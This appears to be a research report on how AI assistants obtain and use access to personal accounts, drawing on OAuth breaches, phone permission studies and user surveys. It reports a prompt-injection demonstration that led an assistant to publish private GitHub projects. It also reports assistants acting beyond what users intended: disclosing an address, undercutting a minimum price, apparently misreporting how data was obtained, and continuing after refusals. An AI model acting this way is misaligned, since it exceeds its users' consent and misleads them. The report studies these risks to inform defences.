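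Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how it was organized. On August 17, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23, six days later. It found 104 working keys to its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Customers can paste such keys into support requests, so a token held by Drift's website chatbot could also have exposed the systems of customers who had never heard of Drift.

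Okta, which makes login software, also used Drift, and the thief tried a stolen token there. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits a single control with stopping the attempt. Okta had set Salesforce to accept the token only from a short list of internet addresses, and the thief's wasn't on it. Few companies do this, according to CyberScoop, because someone has to set up the list by hand with help from every supplier involved.

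Attackers soon used the same method again, breaking into Gainsight, another app with many connections to Salesforce, and using its tokens to enter customers' accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* dates this campaign to late October 2025.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The closest precedent for a personal assistant is an incident from April 2026. In June 2025 the startup Context.ai had released "AI Office Suite", a consumer product that anyone could sign up for. Its AI agents prepared presentations and documents and could act in the user's other apps. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account and, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), granted "Allow All" permissions.

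Trend Micro, a security firm, traces the break-in at Context.ai to an infection with password-stealing software around February 2026. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the product down. It did not learn until April 19, from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which closing the servers would not have revoked.

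According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google work account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. These systems held customers' website settings, which often include passwords and keys, and the attacker could read the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their passwords and keys, and it closed the incident in October 2026. It warned that the theft at Context.ai might have affected hundreds of users at many other organizations.

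Vercel's explanation begins with the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel was never its customer and that Vercel's own settings let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both explanations can be right, since the employee, Vercel's administrators and Context.ai, which offered the "Allow All" option, could each have made the grant narrower.

Longo and colleagues report that in mid-2025 Microsoft changed its recommended settings so that an administrator must approve outside apps before employees can connect them. People with private mailboxes have no administrator, so they have to catch any mistake themselves.

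### Thirty hours out of 8,760

Suppose a person uses an app connected to their mailbox for five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. A standing token works for all 8,760 hours of the year, so a thief has 288 hours to steal and use it for every hour the person uses the app.

Now suppose that a company stores the keys of 1,000 such users, and that a thief gets in once, at a random moment, and copies everything. If people's sessions are spread evenly around the clock, the number of working keys in the haul depends on how long each key lasts:

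| Type of key | Hours a year with a working key | Working keys in the haul |
|---|---|---|
| Standing token | 8,760 | 1,000 |
| Key that lasts one hour from the start of each daily session | 365 | About 42 |
| Key that ends with each five-minute session | About 30 | 3 or 4 |

The middle row applies only if the company can't renew the keys by itself. Most access tokens already expire after about an hour, but a company that also stores refresh tokens belongs in the first row, because the thief can take those too. Short-lived keys help only if the user is involved in issuing each new one, or if something outside the company's control issues it.

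The table also applies only to a thief who leaves soon after getting in. A thief who can watch the store for a full day will see a new key for every user who opens the app that day, and the Drift thief was active for at least ten days. Against a thief who stays that long, short-lived keys allow more time for detection but protect few accounts.

Short-lived keys also do little to limit how much a thief can take with each one. A thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in less than five minutes, the length of one of the sessions described above. The thief had spent days exploring first, which expiring keys would have made harder. Still, a key that opens a whole mailbox for five minutes may let a thief copy much of it. Narrowing a grant reduces the loss from a successful theft, while shortening it mainly makes theft less likely.

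### From fixed apps to assistants

An assistant's maker faces the same problem storing access tokens as Salesloft and Context.ai, probably with more tokens per person. Netskope estimates ten grants for each agent, so a firm with 1,000 employees and five agents per employee would have about 50,000 live tokens. The inputs are Netskope's guesses, but even a much smaller number would be hard to review. Ordinary users already accumulate grants. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) found 455 different apps with access to data on its participants' Google accounts, nearly half of them with two or more permissions. People do not reliably remember which apps they have connected.

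Defenses against thieves are less useful when the assistant goes wrong. Okta's list of allowed addresses stopped the Drift thief, who connected from an address that wasn't on it. An assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email connects from an allowed address, with its own valid key, in the middle of a task the user requested. Even a five-minute token would still work at that moment. When Sharma and colleagues simulated requests that changed only the details of a permitted action, ordinary scopes allowed all of them.

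Parkinson and colleagues show that a token can grant an assistant far more access than a task needs. They consider an assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one project requires only two read-only tools and access to that project. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers planted an instruction in a public project that led an assistant with such a token to open its user's private projects and publish their contents. A token that could read only the public project would have prevented this. But that token would not let the assistant repair the code if the user asked for that next, and it is unclear who would issue a new, finer-grained token for each task.

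The methods for detecting excess access also don't transfer well to general assistants. Harkous and colleagues could decide what a PDF converter needed by trying it, because it does the same thing every day. Its developer might change the code or misuse the data, as Gmail users discovered, but an incoming email cannot change what the converter does. Google's review of apps that read mail also relies on this stability, because it vets a developer and a declared function. A general assistant has no function narrow enough to vet. A reviewer can still check how the maker stores tokens, which would have mattered at Context.ai, but can't check what the assistant will do after reading a new email.

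An AI assistant is also more likely than an ordinary app to use a permission it doesn't need. A converter whose code never opens the photo folder will leave the photos alone until its developer or a thief decides to go after them. An assistant's model chooses among all its tools at every step, and it doesn't reliably choose the least powerful one that is sufficient. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave 11 AI agents 544 situations where a tool with fewer privileges was sufficient. Six of the agents picked a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

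## What did phones learn from asking people for permission?

A phone's operating system controls each app's access to the camera, the address book and the owner's location. Apple and Google write the two main systems, so they decide when to ask the owner for permission and which answers to offer. They have changed these rules repeatedly since 2012. Over that period, researchers studied how people responded, often on participants' own phones.

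### All or nothing at installation

Until 2015, an Android user who pressed "Download" saw a page listing the permissions the app requested and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Google did not vet apps at the time, so this page was the main warning about an intrusive app.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people used the warning. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without telling them the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed installations, 4 of 24 people looked (the researchers left out one person who had never installed an app unaided). Ten more knew that the page listed permissions but ignored it, and the other ten had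 never noticed the list.

Few people understood what they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, because a respondent had to tick every correct option and no wrong one. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. The camera question was harder than intended, because the researchers learned only later that any Android app could view and delete photos without permission, which made all four options correct.

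Some of the confusion came from the page itself. It listed the permission to place phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. The page also appeared too often. About 90% of apps triggered it, and three of the people who ignored it in the coffee shop said they used to read it but had stopped.

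The warning had some effect. Five of the 25 people could describe a particular time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions, and many more read other users' reviews, which sometimes discussed permissions. But people had to judge an app on the warning page before using it, and they could refuse one permission only by giving up the app.

### Asking at first use

Apple took a different approach in 2012 with iOS 6, and Google followed in 2015 with Android 6. An app now had to ask permission when it first tried to access the camera or contacts, and the owner could refuse and keep the app. The request also appeared while the person was doing something that might explain why the app needed access.

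Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, found a weakness in this approach before Google adopted it. For a week, 36 people used modified Android phones instead of their own. The phones recorded apps using permissions 27 million times. In 75% of these cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. So a person might sensibly allow a request the first time and never learn that the app kept using the permission in circumstances they would have objected to.

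At the end of the week, the researchers showed each person screenshots taken when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions, and asked whether they would have blocked that use. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 uses they saw, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the app did not need the data for what it was doing. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." The 35% applies only to this sample of sensitive uses, not to all 27 million, most of which were routine, such as checking for an internet connection.

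Asking every time was not realistic. Even if the phone had asked only when an app was about to obtain sensitive data, each person would have faced about 5,100 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds. *How to Ask for Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, had already proposed choosing how to ask based on the permission. Wijesekera and colleagues report that this would have left only 16% of Android's permissions requiring a prompt during use, but they found that even these would have come up far too often. An assistant's approval prompts raise the same problem of fatigue.

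### What people do when the question appears

Cao, Xia and colleagues ran the largest study of actual permission decisions, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (2021). They used online advertisements to recruit 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who each ran a monitoring app on their own phone for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 decisions to allow or deny a permission and asked participants about nearly a third of them immediately afterward.

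People denied 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in a smaller American study three years earlier. They refused the microphone most often (30%), compared with 15% for location and 12% for storage. Refusals varied by country, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina and 33% in Hong Kong. The true rates may be higher, because everyone in the sample had agreed to let researchers monitor their phone for ten dollars.

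The reasons people gave suggest that many considered what the app needed, which is a rough version of the principle of least privilege. People most often allowed a request because they wanted a feature that depended on it. A quarter of refusals came from people who didn't use the feature in question, and nearly another quarter came from people who thought the app shouldn't need the permission.

People refused 12.2% of the requests they said they had expected and more than twice that share, 26.9%, of those they said they had not. They still allowed nearly three-quarters of the unexpected requests. Because the researchers asked about expectations after the decision, some people may have called a request unexpected to justify refusing it.

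Cao and colleagues also report that explanations halve the refusal rate, from 15.4% to 7.1%, but this comparison is doubtful. Some apps show their explanation first, with a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app may never make the official request, so the monitoring software records no refusal. The researchers found 540 such refusals among the English-language messages and left them out of the rates. The 7.1% appears to represent about 128 refusals out of 1,804 explained requests. Adding all 540 to both counts would raise the rate to about 28%, well above the 15.4% for unexplained requests.

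### How well people understand the shorter question

When phones asked for permission during use, people had more context for the decision but less text explaining it. A dialog typically names a whole group of permissions in one line, and the owner has to guess what the group contains. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, studied the effects using two surveys (of 359 and 1,200 people), 20 interviews, and the actual permission settings of 4,636 Android users.

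In the first survey, each person saw four real permission dialogs and chose what the app could do after the user agreed. Only 6.1% got all four completely right, which shows that moving the permission request had not solved the problem of understanding. The figure in 2012 was 3%, but the survey questions were different, so the increase isn't clear progress. Android's phone permission, for example, was described as letting an app "make and manage phone calls". Three-quarters of respondents didn't know that it also revealed the phone's unique ID, which a company can use to track the phone's owner.

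Permissions that covered one simple thing were easier to understand. On Android, 80.5% of respondents correctly described the location permission, but only 8.3% correctly described the contacts permission, which also let an app add entries and see the owner's Google email address. The permission to read all of a user's Gmail has a clearer name than the contacts permission, but it covers many more kinds of information.

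Misunderstanding a permission sometimes affected whether people granted it. In the second survey, a fictional ride-sharing app requested access to the calendar, and 66.4% of iPhone users who misunderstood the permission allowed it, compared with 56.2% of those who understood it. Shen and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in only half of their comparisons, so better understanding would probably make people somewhat more cautious without changing most decisions.

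Apple requires developers to add a sentence explaining each permission request. More than half of the iPhone users surveyed did not realize that the app's developer had written it, and most of them thought it came from the system. They could mistake a company's account of its own behavior for a neutral description.

### "Only while using the app" and "Allow once"

Saying yes to a location request had let an app use that person's location at any time, whether the app was open or closed. In 2017 Apple added a prominent button that allowed location access only while the app was in use, and Google offered the same choice in Android 10. This option addressed the hidden background use that Wijesekera and colleagues had recorded.

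People took up the new option quickly. About 11% of Cao and colleagues' participants had Android 10, and two-thirds of their location grants allowed access only while the app was open. The refusal rate was similar to that on older versions (17% against 15%). The new option therefore seems to have turned many unlimited grants into limited ones without persuading people to refuse more often, although the groups used different phones and may have differed in other ways.

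People may also have learned something from the wording of the button. Shen and colleagues found that 83% of the iPhone users they asked understood that "Always allow" let an app read their location in the background. In a separate 2013 study, only 17% of participants knew that background apps could have the same powers as the one on screen. The questions and participants differed, but the gap is large, and the newer dialog put the two options side by side.

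"Allow once" limits a permission to a single use of the app. Apple introduced it for location in iOS 13, and Google adopted it in Android 11 for location, the camera and the microphone, as The Next Web's *Google introduces one-time location access for apps in Android 11* (2020) reported. According to Android Central's *Android 11 features we love*, the permission ends when the user closes the app, and the app must then ask again. Before this option arrived, Cao and colleagues asked people who had just granted a permission whether they would have preferred to grant it temporarily. They said yes for 24% of grants, and more often when they felt uncomfortable about the decision. These answers show demand for the option, but not how many people choose it when it means being asked again next time.

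Google also made lasting background access harder to get. Android 11 removed "Allow all the time" from the ordinary dialog, so an app could no longer ask for background location when it first opened. Android 10 already reminded people who had chosen that option that an app was using it. Such reminders help people who have forgotten that they granted access. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many users tightened their settings after reminders, but warn that people may get used to them.

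### Location depends on precision and history

People guard their location less closely than the risk might suggest. In a 2012 survey of 186 people, reported in *User-Driven Access Control* by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, participants were less concerned about an app reading their location than about it using the camera or sending text messages. They may have found the consequences harder to picture, since a single reading often reveals little, such as the city where someone is checking the weather.

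Precision changes this, because a reading accurate to a few meters can place someone in a particular clinic or friend's house. Phones now let users share an approximate location instead. Android used to do this with a fixed grid of squares 2 km wide. That hides a person well in a city, but a square in the countryside might contain only a handful of people. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) reports that Android 17 uses a larger area where fewer people live. Google's Gemini assistant already follows a similar principle when it stores a location with a chat.

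Blurring a person's location protects them less when someone has a series of readings than when they have only one. Suppose 10,000 people live in one map square, and one in 200 of them works in a particular square across town. A record of both squares narrows the field to 50 people. If one in 50 of those spends most Sundays in a particular village, a record that includes the village points to a single person, even though no entry is precise. It also shows when that person is away from home.

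In 2014 apps were building such records continuously. Wijesekera and colleagues found that apps obtained each person's location about 4,600 times a day, and about 3,900 of those times were out of the owner's sight. The phone's GPS warning icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly worked out the location from phone masts and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Android 17 instead shows an indicator whenever a non-system app accesses the location by any permitted method, and tapping it lists the apps responsible. The indicator might not appear for an assistant built into the system.

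Android 17 also has a location button that developers can place inside their apps. A user looking for a nearby shop taps it, and the app gets the precise location for that session without asking again. From January 27, 2027, Google will require apps made for Android 17 to use the button if they need a precise location only once or occasionally. Developers who want lasting precise access must explain why the button or an approximate location would not be enough. Google also requires that access to be essential to the app's main purpose or to a major advertised feature. A general assistant could meet that test easily, because its developer can advertise help with almost anything.

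None of these controls limits what an app keeps. A person who taps the button every day for a year gives the app 365 precise readings, and an app that stores them has the location history that one-time access seemed to prevent. An assistant can also learn where someone was or will be from hotel confirmations, calendar entries and restaurant receipts, so a user who refuses access to the location sensor but connects a mailbox may reveal more than they realize.

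### Permissions that lapse when nobody opens the app

Few people go back to check what they have allowed. Only two of Shen and colleagues' 20 interviewees reviewed their settings regularly, and eight said they never would. Yet when the researchers had them look, five quickly spotted a permission they had not expected. In the settings data, about 2,900 of the 4,636 Android users had at least one app built for the old system. These apps received all their permissions at installation, even on a newer phone. Only one of these users had withdrawn any permission from such an app, although all had installed a tool for inspecting permissions.

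Cao and colleagues recorded more activity. Users made about 8% of the observed permission decisions in the settings menu, and 40% of those were withdrawals, or roughly two a month for every three people. Some users do change their minds, but not often enough to manage the permissions of dozens of apps.

Since Android 11, Google has automatically reset an app's permissions if the user doesn't open it for a few months. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that the feature would extend to phones running versions as old as Android 6. They did not report how many permissions it had removed. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company had left "a few months" vague so that developers could not game the limit. Android 12 also stops unused apps from running in the background.

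Android's rule is stricter than the six-month inactivity limit on most OAuth connections, which an app can reset just by checking for new mail. Android counts the time since the user last opened the app, and background activity doesn't reset the count. This is a problem for apps that work in the background, such as a backup program that nobody has reason to open, so Google lets their developers ask the user for an exemption. Many assistants would have good grounds to ask for one, and a user who agreed would lose the protection for the app that perhaps has the most access.

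### Granting access by choosing

Every dialog described so far interrupts the user to ask about something the user may already have made clear. Someone who presses a camera button wants to take a picture. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, in which the system treats such actions as the permission.

In this design, the system supplies the camera button and the app only reserves a space for it. When the user presses the button, the system takes the picture and hands it to the app, which never controls the camera. The app can't draw over the button or fake a press, and the button works only after it has been fully visible for a fifth of a second, so an app can't slip it under a moving finger. A file picker works the same way. The system displays the user's files, the user selects one, and the app receives that file and no information about the others.

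To see how many apps could manage with such access, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps from November 2011. They found 143 cases of an app using a protected resource and judged what kind of access each needed:

| Access needed | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Once or for one session, after the user does something | Taking a photo | 62% |
| At set times or places | Updating a weather forecast | 8% |
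| Permanent | Receiving text messages | 8% |
| None for the app's main function | Advertising | 8% |
| Unclear | | 14% |

Android gave all 100 apps permanent access, but 91 needed access only in direct response to the user. Roesner and colleagues thought scheduled access would cover three more, and that another could display information without being able to read it, which left five that needed permanent access.

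They built a working prototype but did not test it in people's daily lives. They checked it against known security flaws that gave websites improper access to users' devices or data, and concluded that it would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. Most of the 186 survey participants already thought that an app should not be able to reach the camera or their location until they pressed the relevant button, and many assumed that apps worked this way.

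A deceptive app could still trick people into pressing a button, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. The design also can't control what an app does with a photo after receiving it. But users don't have to predict, since they decide about one item when it is needed.

iPhones and Android phones now have photo pickers that give an app only the pictures the user selects. On the Android Developers Blog (2026), Google tells developers who want contacts for sharing or invitations to use a contact picker, and reserves the full address book for apps that can't work without it. Google is extending this approach from reading data to changing it. An app with permission to edit contacts can currently edit all of them, but Schenck (2026) reported in *Android is locking down permissions to keep apps from messing with your contacts* that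 Google plans to separate single edits from bulk ones.

### What carries over to an assistant

Phone dialogs work best when an app uses a permission for one recognizable purpose. Someone who lets a map app read their location can guess what later readings will be for. An assistant may ask for access to a mailbox to find a hotel confirmation, then use that access to look up a medical bill. The request explains only the first task, so the objection Wijesekera and colleagues raised applies more strongly to assistants. Asking for each source when a task first needs it would still be better than asking for everything at setup, because the user would not grant access to sources that no task ever needs.

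The distinction between foreground and background use probably transfers best to assistants. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends asking about background uses separately from those that follow something the user does. An assistant could likewise ask separately about reading mail to fulfill a request and reading it unprompted. The line is harder to draw for an assistant, because a phone can detect whether an app is on the screen, but an assistant may spend an hour on a user's request with the phone in a pocket. The equivalent of "while using the app" would have to be "while working on something I asked for", and the software would need to track which task each access was for.

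Automatic expiry needs a similar adjustment. A rule that revokes access from unused apps will never affect an assistant its user talks to every day, even if the assistant last needed the user's bank account in March. A useful rule would time each source separately and count only uses the user requested. Otherwise an assistant that checks the calendar when nobody is talking to it, as xAI's Grok Bot did, would keep renewing its own access.

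Pickers work well when the user knows which item the assistant needs, such as a contract to summarize. Roesner and colleagues' picker could also search, which helps when the task is to find the item. The user typed a query, each service that held files returned its matches, and the app received only the result the user selected. An assistant could write the query for "find my hotel confirmation", and the user could tap the right email without giving the assistant access to the rest of the mailbox. The user has to be present to tap, so this would not help the passenger whose flight the airline cancels at five in the morning.

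For some background tasks, the phone could do the monitoring instead of the assistant. Roesner and colleagues suggested that a user could set a time or place as the condition for access. If someone wants a reminder when they pass the pharmacy, the phone can track their location and notify the assistant only when they arrive, so the assistant gets no record of where else they went. This works only for conditions the user can name in advance. An assistant asked to notice anything important is more like the five apps that needed permanent access in 2011 than the other 95.

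The location button and the picker are safe only when a person has to press them. If an assistant can tap anything its user can tap, it can press the location button or select a file, and the system will treat this as the user's decision. Google prohibits apps from using Android's accessibility tools, which let software read and operate the screen for people with disabilities, to plan and carry out actions autonomously, partly because such apps can get around Android's privacy controls. But demand for assistants that can operate the screen is growing, and *Android’s most powerful app permission could soon come with a much scarier warning* (Vargas, 2026) describes an unfinished Android permission that may let trusted apps control the screen even while the phone is locked. A phone that allows this will need to distinguish the assistant's taps from its owner's and block any assistant tap that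 would grant the assistant more access.

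## Do people understand what they have granted?

For one day in late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the sequence of events from a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. Muse agreed to a price for a keyboard, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged a visit. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was away and had no idea that anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

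Early press reports treated this as a disclosure without permission. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's superintelligence lab, replied that in similar cases Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, left open whether Muse had permission, since Robb's screenshots could not show what he had allowed earlier.

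Robb then went through the activity with Meta and found that he had, in a sense, given permission. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he granted when he first let Muse onto his Marketplace profile. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had supplied his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He later learned that this covered a reply template containing the address. He thought he had let Muse answer questions about a keyboard, and that it would check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over.

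According to EconoTimes, a small news site, Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb's complaint is about what those controls allowed, so the two accounts no longer conflict much on the facts. Meta and Robb still disagree about whether permission to send messages should include closing a sale and bringing a stranger to the door. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but Muse arranged the sale and the visit through Marketplace messages, which Robb had already approved. Robb was thinking about what the messages could lead to, but the permission he gave was for sending them. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which suggests the company sees some fault in the old one.

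Misunderstanding doesn't explain everything that went wrong. On another of Robb's listings, Muse suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged that this was an error. Robb might not have foreseen it even if he had understood every setting.

A user deciding whether to grant access needs to know which data the assistant can reach, what it can infer by combining that data, what it may do, and how long the permission lasts. Robb knew that Muse could reach his address, but he misjudged what Muse could do with it and didn't realize that one early choice would keep applying to later messages.

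### What an assistant can work out

Emma Roth, a journalist at The Verge, connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts to Muse soon after its launch. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026), a second-hand account of her test, Muse identified the state where she was visiting her family and told her it had used the shipping address on an Amazon order. Anyone who connects an Amazon account can expect the assistant to see delivery addresses, but few would think of the account as a record of where their relatives live.

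Muse also listed Roth's interests, including CrossFit, Labrador retrievers and regional wildlife, in much more detail than the broad categories in her Instagram advertising settings. According to Muse, the interests came from data that Instagram supplies to software but does not display in the app. If so, users can't look through their own accounts to find out what an assistant can reach. But chatbots can be wrong about how they obtained information.

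In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested inference on a larger scale. They built PRIVA-SEE, an app that 465 people ran on their own phones. It requested access to contacts, current location, photos and calendar, plus reminders on iPhones, and participants chose what to share. The app then uploaded at most 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, 5,000 contacts and ten photos. The researchers used a language model to guess sensitive facts about each person and give a reason for each guess. Even a contact list can be revealing, because people often use the organization field to note how they met someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder".

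Participants saw the guesses about themselves and answered questions about them. Radway and colleagues report that the guesses were often both accurate and invasive, and that some concerned other people in the participant's life. Seeing the guesses produced a statistically significant change in participants' stated willingness to share such data in future. This is evidence that many had not understood what their data could reveal, although what people say just after an unpleasant surprise may not predict what they do a month later.

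PRIVA-SEE imitates an advertising company, so its results don't transfer directly to an assistant. It looked for sensitive photos, such as in folders with names like "private", which an assistant booking a dinner has no reason to do. On the other hand, it used an open model on modest hardware and had no access to a mailbox. Muse is closer to PRIVA-SEE than most assistants are, since TIME found that its instructions include inferring goals the user has not mentioned.

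### What it can reach, and for how long

It can be hard to establish what an assistant could access, even after something has gone wrong. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported in September that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that a user must first turn on both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, an Apple setting that opens protected files to a program. Aten said he had granted neither.

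Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether an app like Muse could read a Mac's Messages database without permission. Reece makes a Mac app that, like Muse, runs without the restrictions Apple places on many apps. He added test code to it and tried to read the database on his own computer, but the Mac blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access. When he tried again through another program that had this access, the Mac displayed a prompt that Aten would surely have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission, and that its first explanation, about reading notifications, was fabricated.

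Reece acknowledges that the experiment can't show what happened on Aten's computer. Aten may have allowed something without realizing it, or Muse may have obtained the information in a way nobody has identified. Asking the assistant did not help him find out. Apple announced on October 2 that it would add Mac controls, because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

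Research on how well people keep track of connected apps long predates these assistants. David Balash, Xiaoyuan Wu and colleagues ran two online surveys for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, starting in spring 2021. In the first, they showed 432 people a typical Google consent screen and asked whether they remembered granting an app this kind of access. 52% did, while 89% remembered using a Google account to sign in to another service, which usually shares much less data.

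For the second survey, 214 of these people installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps connected to their account. Of these accounts, 67% had at least one connected app, not counting services that used Google only for signing in. The difference between 52% and 67% suggests some people had forgotten their apps, but it doesn't measure how many, because the second survey included only people who used Gmail as their main account and agreed to take part again.

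Participants spent a minute exploring Google's list, then marked each entry to keep or remove. They also answered detailed questions about their newest app, their oldest one and one chosen at random. Balash and colleagues found that most were only slightly concerned, or not concerned at all, about the access these apps had. They worried most about apps seeing personal information such as their email address, and less about apps that could read their mail, calendar or stored files, which is nearly the reverse of how risky these kinds of access are. Some participants said they believed Google had vetted the apps, so Google's name on the consent screen may have reassured them about companies they knew little about.

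People distinguished between apps once they saw the list. The odds that they wanted to keep an app were about six times as high if they had used it recently, and about six times as high if they considered it beneficial. People who wanted to change what an app could access were much more likely to want to remove it. Many asked for a way to limit individual permissions. Without one, they could reduce an app's access only by removing it.

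Before the survey, 79% had rarely or never reviewed their connected apps. Afterwards, 95% wanted a reminder at least once a year. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but a yearly reminder is a modest request and would address the problem directly. People seem able to make reasonable decisions about old grants when reminded of them, but they seldom look on their own.

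It is even harder to know when an AI assistant's access has ended. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. OpenAI's dots, always-on helpers introduced this autumn, can share memory with ChatGPT. According to Grantham-Philips, users can turn this sharing off, but doing so does not automatically delete information the agent has already received.

### Expert users judge by what they can see

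People who work with AI agents every day might understand them better. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The participants used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

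In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or nonexistent. The two results are not directly comparable because survey respondents picked from prepared answers, while interviewees had to explain themselves. However, 63% of survey respondents sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, which is a sign of overconfidence.

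The practitioners' understanding came mostly from checking the agent's work. About three-quarters reviewed its changes by hand, and two-thirds read its logs or the reasoning it displayed. One interviewee could judge "only observable things" and did not know what went on underneath. Others could not tell how the agent decided when to ask permission, or what it did when it passed part of a job to other agents in the background.

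Checking results works fairly well for code, because a programmer can inspect each changed line and restore an earlier version. It works much less well when an assistant only reads. If it opens 300 emails to answer one question, the mailbox looks the same afterward, so the user has nothing to check unless the maker provides a log. Even among these practitioners, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 46% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed.

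Nearly all of them (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access. This preference is sensible if the main worry is a damaged project, but read-only access does little to protect private information, as Shane Mac found with his bank accounts.

The practitioners were much stricter about personal information than the designers of most assistants expect users to be. Asked about various kinds of access, 59% said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information. They may be cautious because they are experts, or it may be that an agent hardly ever needs someone's mail to fix a program. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that people refuse such access only because they don't understand the technology.

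Like Robb, several interviewees had used an agent that stayed within its permissions but did more than they had asked. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need separate ways to refuse a single step and to rule out a whole approach. An agent told "You may not open my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, so a user who wants to prevent that needs a broader instruction, such as "do nothing that requires my password".

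These users are unusually well informed, and they chose to take part, many after seeing the survey on social media or hearing about it from a professional contact. If they find it hard to tell what an agent is doing, an ordinary person with a connected mailbox probably finds it harder. But the study did not test this, and it covered different products. A study that applied Balash's method to today's assistants would provide better evidence. It would show people a log of what an assistant had opened in their accounts and ask what surprised them.

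### Would a clearer screen have helped?

Robb's case supports better wording. Meta could have told him in one sentence that Muse would send his address to buyers and agree to pickups without asking him, and he would probably have chosen differently. Phone users seem to understand plain statements like this, since most of the iPhone owners in Shen's study knew that "Always allow" included location access in the background. Radway and colleagues want phones to also warn people, more than once, about what an app could infer from the data they share.

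Such improvements can take a long time to reach people. In September 2021, about three years after Google proposed its item-by-item consent screen, Balash and colleagues still found all-or-nothing screens in popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom. People also have to read the screen, and most of the Android users whom Felt and colleagues watched did not look at the permissions page. Fewer than half of the surveyed practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. A longer explanation could make this worse, since 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read.

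A more basic objection is that consent given once, at the start, cannot specify what a general assistant will do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu and colleagues asked people to imagine training a future personal assistant for tasks such as planning a trip, banking or getting support during a pregnancy. For each kind of data an app might need, participants could always share it, never share it, or share or refuse it this time and be asked again next time. Few requests got the same answer from all 203 American participants. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on their answers, reports that the same person would share their location for one purpose and refuse it for another.

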